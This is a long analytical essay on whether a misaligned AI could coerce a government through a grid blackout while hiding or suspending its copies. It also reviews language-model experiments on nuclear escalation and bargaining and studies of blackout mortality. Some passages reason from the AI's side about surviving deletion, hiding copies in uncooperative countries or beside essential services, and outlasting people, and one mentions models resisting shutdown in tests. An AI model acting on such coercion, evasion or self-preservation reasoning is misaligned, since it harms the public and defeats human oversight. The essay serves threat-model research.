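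The network may fail before the computers do. Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* puts the usual life of telecom batteries at around eight hours. Sites with generators last longer, but phone masts and exchanges are numerous and hard to refuel. A government might also cut the networks on purpose. An AI that relies on bargaining could then have days of computing left but no way to send its demands, so losing the network could matter more to it than losing the chips.

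If the outage lasts for weeks, the site needs people and spare parts. Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers and switchgear so severe that some owners buy second-hand equipment or untested substitutes, which may have caused several failures. Physical damage takes longest to repair. In April 2026 Amazon expected to need several months to restore its damaged Gulf sites, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September it was still replacing the infrastructure.

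### What a dormant AI cannot do

A dormant AI cannot check whether the government has met its demand, answer offers, renew the threat, or restore the power when it gets what it wants, all of which a coercer must do.

Suppose the AI goes to sleep on the first day of the blackout and sets itself to wake on the thirtieth. If the cabinet gives in on the tenth day, people still go without power for twenty more. Ministers who foresee this would gain little by conceding early. They would do better to spend the time restoring the grid themselves, and could still concede on the thirtieth day if that failed. Schelling's condition of assurance therefore fails even if the AI intends to keep its promise.

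Suspending itself gives the AI one bargaining advantage. In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer benefits from a reputation for obstinacy, and a suspended AI cannot concede, though it also cannot accept a surrender. The commitment would work best if the government had to decide before the suspension began, so threatening to suspend itself may help the AI more than actually doing so.

The AI could leave a simple program running to restore the power when some condition was met. But it would be hard to choose a condition that a simple program can check. The program could look for a public announcement, but a government can issue a false one. To find out whether the developer had actually stopped deleting copies, the program would need much of the AI's ability, and so more chips, more power and a working network. A program that capable could also be discovered while it was running, which the AI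 was trying to avoid.

Even a fully operational AI might be unable to restore service. It can close circuit breakers it has opened, but if the blackout has burned out a transformer, power won't return until a crew installs a new one, whatever the AI has promised. The more lasting the damage it does, the less it can offer in return for compliance.

### What people can do while it sleeps

Meanwhile, people can disconnect the machines the AI used, erase the copies they find, rebuild the grid's control systems from clean software and replace damaged equipment. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, give a rough idea of how long rebuilding takes. In two of the major 2025 outages that Donnellan and colleagues list, the retailer Marks & Spencer could not sell online for 46 days and the carmaker Jaguar stopped production for five weeks.

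Both companies had electricity throughout. A utility rebuilding during a blackout would find the work harder, but it would have the whole government's support and could restore the most important parts first. If rebuilding also took the utility five to seven weeks, an AI that was dormant for one week would still have most of its control over the grid when it restarted, but one dormant for two months would probably have lost it.

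An AI can survive a blackout in storage but lose its means of threatening anyone. That loss would end the coercion even if nobody had found a single copy of the AI. The calculations of removal risk in the previous sections do not include this possibility.

The size of the removal risk is very uncertain, and nobody has measured it. A stored copy is much harder to notice than a running one because it draws no power and sends no messages. But it cannot move when investigators get close, and they may be able to trace its location from records made while it was running.

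The risk of an AI being wiped depends heavily on where it runs. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres are very hard to keep secret, and satellites can spot them because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Outsiders often do not know who is using the chips inside, but owners could check their own machines, so an AI confined to a few big sites with cooperative owners would be at high risk. Copies in countries that refused to help, or on machines nobody connected with the AI, would lower the risk. Sharing a site with services people need would also lower it. Microsoft lists emergency responders and healthcare systems among the users of its cloud, and a government would hesitate to wipe machines that also served ambulances.

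The blackout would also hamper the investigators, who need power and networks for their search. They would probably find the obvious copies early and then make slower progress, so the constant 2 per cent a day in the earlier examples may be too low for the first week and too high for the third month. The slower search would not help the AI much, because a copy that nobody can find may never be started again, and running it would require the kind of hardware that people were watching.

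### Falling behind

An AI that is switched off keeps its abilities while competing models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, which is equivalent to 3 per cent in a week, 14 per cent in a month and 50 per cent in three months. After six months offline, an AI that had matched the best models in January would be competing with models trained with 2.2 times as much computing power.

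New hardware can also be built quickly. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. By November 2026, the Abilene site alone had computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. xAI had trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000. If an AI stayed dormant for four months, a large new cluster could be running by the time it restarted, perhaps with a model assigned to find that AI.

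Fivefold growth a year is about 0.44 per cent a day. If the AI's prospects were proportional to its computing power relative to the leading models, it would lose that fraction of its future's value each day it was offline. An AI whose future is worth 500, as in the earlier example, would initially lose about 2.2 a day. In that example, the AI lost 10 a day to the risk of removal, so on these numbers the danger of deletion matters between four and five times as much as the danger of obsolescence.

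Assuming that capability is proportional to training compute is crude, because doubling the compute does not make a model twice as capable. A small lead might decide a contest between an attacker and the systems defending a grid, or it might make no difference. Growth in training compute could also slow if a government that had just lost a grid to an AI halted the training of new ones, and the sleeper would then fall behind more slowly.

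How much the AI loses also depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it could have spent those months improving itself or gaining control of more machines, it loses that growth while dormant, in addition to losing ground to its rivals. If it would only have been kept under guard in one data centre, it loses very little. An AI might also not mind being overtaken by its successors if it expected them to share its goals.

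### How long machines would run without people

All of this assumes that somebody maintains the power stations and the chips. People have long disputed what would happen if nobody did. The dispute is usually about an AI that has killed everyone, but a milder version applies here, because workers in a blackout might refuse to maintain the AI's machines or be unable to reach them.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and replace the many parts that break. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains, which depends on knowledge that is largely in engineers' heads. The AI could learn these skills, but it would have to practise them first, and that practice would be easier for people to detect than hidden intentions.

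Recent experience supports the claim that AI data centres need constant attention. Training can make hundreds of thousands of chips power up and down within milliseconds. Business Report's *How millisecond demand swings are quietly destroying data center hardware* describes batteries that needed replacing within weeks or months because of these swings. Carrier Management (2026) reports cracked gas turbines at Colossus and broken cranks on smaller engines elsewhere. The Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time, even though it had a full staff to bring it back.

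There are good replies to this. The worst wear comes from swings in load during training, and an AI that ran at a steady load, or hardly ran at all, would avoid much of it. People also cause many of the failures they are there to prevent, and an empty building would at least avoid those. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 92 per cent of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The CME failure began with a maintenance mistake. In 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility, and the fire permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

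One argument that the machines would last is that an AI does not need the whole grid. Solar panels burn no fuel, stored chips age slowly, and one protected site with its own power might be enough for a restart. A commenter on the AI Impacts article complained that it overlooked such partial remedies because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side.

The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of site. A large AI campus needs a large, steady power supply, and a national grid needs people to repair faults and match generation to demand. The record of the past two years suggests that such a campus would be unlikely to run unattended for many weeks. A small installation with solar panels and batteries might run for much longer, but with only a small fraction of the AI's former computing power. Nobody has tested either kind of site by leaving it unattended.

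AI may eventually be able to do the maintenance itself. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Just to stay powered on, it would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything it runs on. She wrote in January 2026 that today's systems clearly can't do this, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

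In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing robots far more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious obstacle, because they lack the touch of a human hand and a robot that needs a repair every week cannot replace a worker. He points to small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still have not.

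Lee and Cotra also disagree about factory know-how. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants from textbooks. Cotra answers that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

For an AI that coerces people, an intermediate stage may matter more than full independence. Cotra and Lee discuss such a stage, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical jobs that robots cannot. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. If Lee is right, an AI that blacks out a region harms the sort of people it needs. They would have to keep repairing its turbines while their own homes were cold, and Lee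 doubts that people would accept this arrangement even without a blackout.

### When suspension is cheap

Suspension does an AI almost no harm if it is short and the AI controls how it ends. Suppose an AI has copies at sites its opponents cannot reach, one of which has its own power, and it suspends itself for three days and then restarts without outside help. At a removal risk of 2 per cent a day, it has a 94 per cent chance of surviving. In those three days the leading models move ahead by about 1 per cent and no utility has time to rebuild its control systems, so the argument from self-suspension is nearly right for this AI.

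A three-month outage in data centres run by its opponents would be much worse for the AI. At the same daily risk of detection, people would probably have caught it by then, and its rivals would have had 50 per cent more computing to train on. The utility would probably have shut it out of the grid, and it would need its opponents' staff to switch it back on. An AI that accepted these terms would have come close to surrendering, and would have done better to bargain for the storage of its weights while it could still make a threat.

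The AI in the January scenario has a third data centre on another grid, so it can save its work at the first two sites and keep bargaining from the third without shutting down completely. But investigators could then find the running site, and losing it could leave the AI with only the dormant copies. The AI can hide by going silent or keep control of the crisis by staying active, but the claim that it could outlast people without giving anything up requires it to do both.

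## Experiments with AI models: patience, cost and concession under pressure

An AI that loses little by waiting has a reason to hold out, but existing models don't always act on such reasons. Researchers have recently put language models into simulated crises and bargaining games and recorded when they conceded. The models didn't control a power grid and had nothing of their own at risk, but the tests can still show whether systems trained like today's tend to concede, and what strengthens or weakens that tendency.

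### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the closest thing so far to an experiment on coercion between AIs. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

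On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, which the models saw only as verbal descriptions. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Another was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The rest escalated from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

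No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was the return to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Models de-escalated only by choosing a less violent action than before.

Threats mostly failed to make the opponent back down. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at least as severe as a tactical nuclear strike. Opponents usually escalated in return. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

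The models' refusal to concede did not ensure that they won, though it seems at first to support the idea that an AI would not be the first to give way. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so for each model that held out and won, another held out and lost. In one game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than nuclear signalling. One side slowly lost territory throughout without making a concession or fighting harder. An AI that behaved this way might well outlast a government, but it might also do nothing while investigators deleted its copies.

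### How deadlines reversed the ranking

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn maximum. The other twelve ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and the side holding more territory at that point won. The two sets of games produced almost opposite rankings.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
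| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. In a typical game without one, the most extreme action it took was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically threatened to destroy cities. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold.

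The AI in the January scenario also faces a kind of deadline, since its developer is deleting it copy by copy. If it behaved like GPT-5.2, the government could learn little from weeks of mild conduct about what the AI would do when only one copy was left. There is reason to expect this, because in Saklakov's model an AI that is running out of time can gain by attacking instead of waiting.

The evidence for the reversal is thin, however. With so few games, a swing as large as Claude's would occur about 6 times in 100 even if deadlines made no difference. The deadlines also came with particular stories. In one, the leaders learned that defeat would mean their imprisonment or execution, and in another that the enemy was about to launch a first strike. The models may have been responding to these higher stakes rather than to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate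 the two.

The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and misunderstandings. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne writes at one point as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to go to all-out war. The post adds that both of GPT-5.2's games ended immediately after the accident, so the model could not respond to it.

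### Did the models refuse to concede, or did the game?

The rules gave the players little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. The instructions also discouraged compromise. One scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and another stated that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The eight concessions would have been useless to a model that only tried to win.

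League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, where AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players managed a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again in a second version in which Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which Red had an explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

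League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the stated objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's games. They propose testing the two separately with a few hundred runs of a single model. If the objective explains the difference, the result is not reassuring about a misaligned AI. Such an AI would already have a goal when the crisis began, so it would resemble Red in the third version more than the players who chose their own aims.

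Another explanation is that the models learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy has much more on threats, commitment and resolve than on how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts for private meetings that never reach the training data. Panda and Reddie's main complaint is that games between models produce data about models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a serious objection to using such games to plan for human wars. It matters less here, where the question is what an AI would do, but it does mean Payne's games don't show whether a human government would hold out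 against an AI.

A later experiment suggests that some models will accept defeat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a long crisis. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none, so launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was losing badly and could win only by launching, so declining to launch meant accepting defeat.

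In this version, with prompts in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10 per cent of runs and accepted defeat in the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 97 per cent and GPT-5.2 in all of them. In another version, the country was already winning comfortably and did not need to launch. Opus never launched, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.2 launched in every run.

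GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's games without a deadline but launched every time in Touchent's tests, so it makes little sense to call the model either stubborn or yielding. Touchent tested one-off decisions against an opponent that could not hit back, which is quite different from a contest of endurance. But the results do show that Payne's finding of no concessions at all does not hold for language models in general. Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, so the finding may not hold for their successors either.

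### Games in which waiting has a price

The cost of holding out in a nuclear crisis game is implicit in the story. Bargaining experiments can use an explicit numerical cost, which lets researchers compare a model's behaviour with the theory of patience.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, play a war of attrition. The prize was worth 5 to each player. The cost of staying in was 2 in the first round, 1 in the second, 0.5 in the third and so on. The total was always less than 4 however long the game lasted, so a player who was sure the other would eventually quit would always gain by waiting.

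The models tended to finish early. In a notable share of games, both surrendered at the same moment even though they could talk to each other, so both bore the costs and neither got the prize. Some of these double surrenders came from the set-up, because the program counted any game still running at round 30 as a mutual surrender and treated unreadable answers as decisions to continue. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the model further on the game, the double surrenders disappeared and one player conceded to the other, as the theory predicts.

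Both players had the same prize and costs, so the experiment cannot show whether a player that loses less per round lasts longer. A version with unequal costs would test the claim about the AI's advantage much more directly.

In a different game, larger models took longer to agree than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a contract for up to ten rounds, and each knew both sides' discount factors. Perfectly rational players would have settled after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, and the most capable ones took the longest, at 3.25. Once delay is counted, they lost about a third of the available gain, compared with less than 4 per cent for perfectly rational players.

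Almost 99 per cent of the negotiations ended in agreement, which suggests that the extra rounds were not due to stubbornness. Liang and Xu attribute them to a search for better terms, in which capable models make and reject several proposals while weaker ones settle for a crude early offer. As theory predicts, the models settled sooner when the buyer was less patient. They took 2.63 rounds when the buyer had a factor of 0.4, compared with 3.39 when both sides had a factor of 0.9.

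Of the variables tested in the experiment, the stated discount factors also had the most influence on who got the better deal, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained differences in how the two sides divided the gain. Because these discount factors were only numbers in a prompt, Liang and Xu distinguish the patience that an agent acts on from the real cost of delay to whoever it represents. For example, a firm that badly needs a deal this week can instruct its agent to negotiate as if it could wait all year.

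A misaligned AI might be able to make itself bargain as if delay did it no harm, even while it was losing copies every day, so a government could not safely infer its true position from how it bargained. An AI that could wait for months might also settle quickly because its training had made it agreeable.

Weaker models do seem to have something like that habit. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people haggling over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People usually met in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, so the copy playing the seller gave up the entire $10,000 between the two limits.

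Shah and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1-mini as tending "to yield prematurely". They base this on how the buyer's offers moved, but the buyer ended up with the best price it could get, so the description is awkward. The versions in which only one side had a good alternative or little time pressure are more useful here. The models mostly ignored these differences, and some made larger concessions when they were in the stronger position. If an AI reasoned this badly about leverage, losing little in a crisis would not help it.

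More capable models bargain better. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili et al., 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then conceded in measured steps. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. Success went with both patience and a willingness to concede eventually, so an AI that never moved from its first demand would not be following the winner's strategy.

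Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models to imitate example negotiations. The models held out for better terms and roughly doubled their share of the gains, but they reached fewer deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded the models for the results of live negotiations, pushed them back towards closing deals on worse terms. The rewards did not distinguish between walking away from a bad offer and accepting one.

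A model's readiness to wait can depend as much on its latest round of training as on what it loses by waiting. This makes it hard to predict a misaligned AI's behaviour from its situation alone. It also limits what we can infer from the bargaining experiments, because they used models that developers had trained to be helpful, and a misaligned AI might not be. Some models have resisted shutdown in staged tests, but those tests do not measure how much loss a model would accept to stay running.

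In all of these bargaining games, the models negotiated with other models. An AI might concede more or less readily to a government cabinet in the second week of a blackout than to a copy of GPT-5.2.

### Acting as if something hurts

Researchers have also tested whether a cost can change what a model does when there is no sign that the model suffers.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but also told them that the highest-scoring option came with pain of a certain intensity. In another version, a lower-scoring option came with pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each had at least one threshold of intensity beyond which they gave up points in most of their answers to avoid the pain or get the pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM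 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

The pain was only a phrase in the prompt, so nothing happened to a model that picked the painful option. The phrase was still enough to change the models' choices. They may have given up points because people in their training texts avoid pain, or because they responded to the phrase as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Descriptions of other people's suffering may work in a similar way. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often when it reasoned in Japanese. In one test, he kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent. The model's Japanese reasoning often brought up moral costs and the deaths of millions, which the prompt had not mentioned.

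The same link appeared within the English runs. In the version where the country was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, and Touchent compiled the list of moral words after looking at the results. If it did, human suffering could influence an AI that felt none of its own and give it a reason to end a blackout. The argument from painlessness leaves out this reason. Such an influence would be unreliable, though, since five models launched in most runs in every language.

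Similarly, when Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened a pain-linked pattern in their models' internal states, the models' choices changed, whether or not the models felt anything. A government trying to put pressure on an AI needs to know which losses change the AI's choices and in which direction. Whether the AI suffers matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but knowing that would not settle how long it would hold out.

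Payne suggests that his models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He did not test this idea, and he offers the alternative explanation that people might also use nuclear weapons under enough pressure but have never faced that much. The nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao, quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, thinks the problem may go beyond a lack of emotion, because models may not understand stakes as people do.

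Faced with certain defeat, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually accepted it, while GPT-5.2 launched every time. Presumably neither model feels fear, so a lack of fear cannot fully explain whether a model gives way. A government that knew an AI felt no pain would therefore still not know whether the AI would give way.

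## Mortality studies: what a power outage costs people

An AI might lose little during a blackout, but people would start dying within hours. New York City lost power at about four in the afternoon on 14 August 2003, and parts of the city had no power until the next evening. Researchers later estimated that the outage caused about 90 deaths in those two days. On an ordinary summer day, about 160 of the city's eight million residents would die. The premise that blackouts kill within days is therefore correct, but the argument that humans must concede first also depends on how many people die and whether the daily toll grows as an outage continues.

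### Why one blackout has several death tolls

Officials usually count a death only if a doctor or coroner has linked it to the disaster. *The power of power* (Simply Statistics, 2012) reports that New York's health department counted six deaths, mostly from carbon monoxide. If a man took the stairs because the lift had stopped and his heart failed on the way, his death certificate would probably not mention the outage.

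The estimate of 90 counts excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled New York's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and day of the week, and measured how far deaths on the two blackout days rose above the expected level. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and all other deaths by 25 per cent. This method includes deaths like that of the man on the stairs, though it cannot identify them individually, and its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts deaths on a normal day.

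The gap between the two methods' results was even wider in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid on 20 September 2017. The official toll stayed at 64 for months because, as *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains, it included only people whose death records named the hurricane as a cause. A government institute also had to confirm each case, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. In a study for the island's government, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018. Ignoring the many people who left the island lowers their estimate to 1,191, because a larger population would have had more deaths even without the hurricane.

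Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December 2017. But those households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, so the true number of excess deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 793 to 8,498.

A cabinet facing an AI's demands would have to rely on certified deaths and news reports alone, because excess deaths take weeks to calculate. A blackout can also interrupt the data. When Spain lost power in 2025, its system for monitoring daily deaths stopped receiving notifications for a few days. In the first week, ministers might know of only a small fraction of the deaths, or might act on rumours of far more.

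### What the main studies found

In February 2021 extreme cold brought the Texas grid close to collapse, and roughly 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The state's final count was 246 deaths, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The Texas radio station KUT (2021) reported that BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in one week, with a range of 426 to 978. Some of these people would have died even with the power on. The official count, for example, includes 22 deaths caused by hazardous roads.

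The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened in mild weather. Most people had power again after about ten hours, though full restoration in Spain took until the next morning. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, while officials had confirmed seven. It found no clear increase in Portugal. Spain's monitoring system gave a similar estimate of 147, but García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about the cause in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. The range for the 147 estimate included zero, and eleven other three-day periods in their comparison data had a larger excess.

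To compare these events, the table below converts their mortality figures to excess deaths per million people per day. In the places studied, about 20 to 25 people per million die on an ordinary day.

| Event | Excess deaths | People and period | Per million per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 million, 2 days | 6 |
| Puerto Rico, first two weeks | 25 to 50 a day | 3.3 million | 8 to 15 |
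| Puerto Rico, to end of February 2018 | 2,975 | 3.3 million, 162 days | 6 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 12 million, 7 days | 8 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 45 million, 3 days | 1 |

(The daily numbers for Puerto Rico's first two weeks come from Irizarry (2018), in *Estimating mortality rates in Puerto Rico after hurricane María*.)

In every case, the outage and whatever came with it killed fewer people per day than ordinary causes did. The death rate in a region under this kind of threat would rise by roughly a twentieth to two thirds, which is a serious disaster but far from a collapse.

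The Texas rate depends heavily on who is counted as exposed. Spread over all of the roughly 29 million Texans, it falls to about 3. It rises if only time without power is counted, because many of the 12 million had power for part of the period. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* cites an estimate of 227 million customer-hours of lost supply, or about 26 million person-days if each customer is a household of 2.7 people. Dividing the 702 deaths by that gives 27 per million people for each day without power. The same adjustment raises Spain's rate from 1 to about 9. For an AI planning a continuous blackout in January, 27 is probably the most relevant of these numbers, though it includes every excess death in the state, whether or not the outage caused it.

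Maria's rate includes the effects of wind, floods and blocked roads, which an attack on the grid would not cause. Multiplying a rate from a short outage by a longer duration is also risky, because people who depend on electrical equipment may die on the first day and people who have run out of medicine on the tenth. Simply Statistics used New York's rate to predict about 14 deaths from a three-day outage in Baltimore, and called the assumption that the rate would carry over a big "if". Findings on outages around Tokyo give reason to doubt that assumption. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that found an 11 per cent rise in deaths after a typhoon cut the power in 2019, while *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality.

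### A blackout in a heat wave

No large city has lost all its power during the worst heat it can expect, so researchers have simulated it. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, modelled a five-day heat wave in three American cities. In their model, every home lost power for two days, and supply returned gradually over the remaining three.

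| City | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in a blackout | Added deaths per million per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 | 32 |
| Phoenix | 19 | about 13,250 | about 1,800 |

A power outage adds the most deaths in Phoenix because the city is very hot and almost every home has air conditioning. The heat wave kills nearly 1 per cent of the city's population if the power fails, but far fewer people than in Detroit when it stays on, because only about half of Detroit's homes have central air conditioning.

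The Phoenix estimate needs more caution than the other two. The simulation converts each resident's indoor temperature into an equivalent outdoor temperature and applies a known relationship between outdoor heat and deaths. For Phoenix, that relationship is based on temperatures of roughly 33 to 41 °C, with each extra degree raising deaths by about 5.5 per cent. The simulated toll is around eighty times the normal number of deaths for five days. If the simulation extended the same slope to higher temperatures, some residents must have had equivalent temperatures more than 80 degrees above the bottom of that range, and there are no data for temperatures that high.

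Stone and colleagues support their result by comparing it with the death rate among homeless people in the Phoenix area, about 1.6 per cent of whom died from heat in 2021. But they acknowledge that those deaths occurred over a whole warm season, while the simulated ones occurred over five days. The simulation may overestimate deaths because it assumes everyone stays at home, with no evacuation or emergency cooling centres. It may also underestimate them because it assumes working hospitals, which would be overwhelmed by the number of patients it predicts. A summer blackout in Phoenix could clearly kill far more people than any outage on record, but the simulation is a poor guide to how many.

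### The order in which harm arrives

Electrical medical equipment fails when its batteries run out. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 per cent of New York households include someone who uses such equipment. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how lifts stop at once, along with the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors. A person who depends on supplemental oxygen can therefore be stuck on the tenth floor without water on the first evening.

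Carbon monoxide poisoning comes next, usually within the first day or two, because people run generators and cookers indoors. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* calls it a major hazard of widespread outages. Carbon monoxide killed 19 people in Texas. In Spain and Portugal, poisoning and fires from improvised power, heat and light caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported.

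The season and the building determine how soon the temperature becomes dangerous. Hypothermia caused 161 of the 246 official deaths in Texas, so it is the main danger in the January scenario. Only 25 of the official deaths came from illnesses that got worse, for example because people missed dialysis or ran out of oxygen, but death certificates often don't record the link between such deaths and the disaster.

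Water, sewage and medical care can fail over days and weeks. *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria* (Lugo and Rivera, 2023) reports that 20 of Puerto Rico's 51 wastewater plants were out of service a month after the storm, and suggests that the lack of clean water contributed to a rise in fatal sepsis. Only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power restored by then, and dialysis clinics appear to have run short of generator fuel and clean water (*Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*). In the survey by Kishore and colleagues, 14 per cent of households could not get medicines, and families blamed about a third of deaths after the storm on delayed or missed care.

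Shortages of fuel and food affect everyone, but they appear to kill more slowly. *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Maternal Health* describes people in Puerto Rico queuing for supplies for hours in the heat. None of the mortality studies reports starvation as a significant cause of death, because food kept arriving from outside.

Some deaths from a power outage occur after power is restored. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with those that did not. Mortality was slightly higher in the affected homes, and the difference appeared in the third to fifth weeks. So a government that conceded in the second week would not save everyone the outage had already harmed.

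### Whether the daily toll rises or falls

Puerto Rico offers the best evidence on long outages, because households there went without electricity for an average of 84 of the 102 days to the end of December. Lugo and Rivera estimated monthly excess deaths for 16 causes. Their estimates add up to 43 excess deaths a day in the last eleven days of September, 20 a day in October, 9 in November and 7 in December. The number then stayed between about 8 and 10 a day until the end of March. Irizarry found the same pattern in total deaths, with a spike of about two weeks followed by a death rate around 10 per cent above normal that lasted past December.

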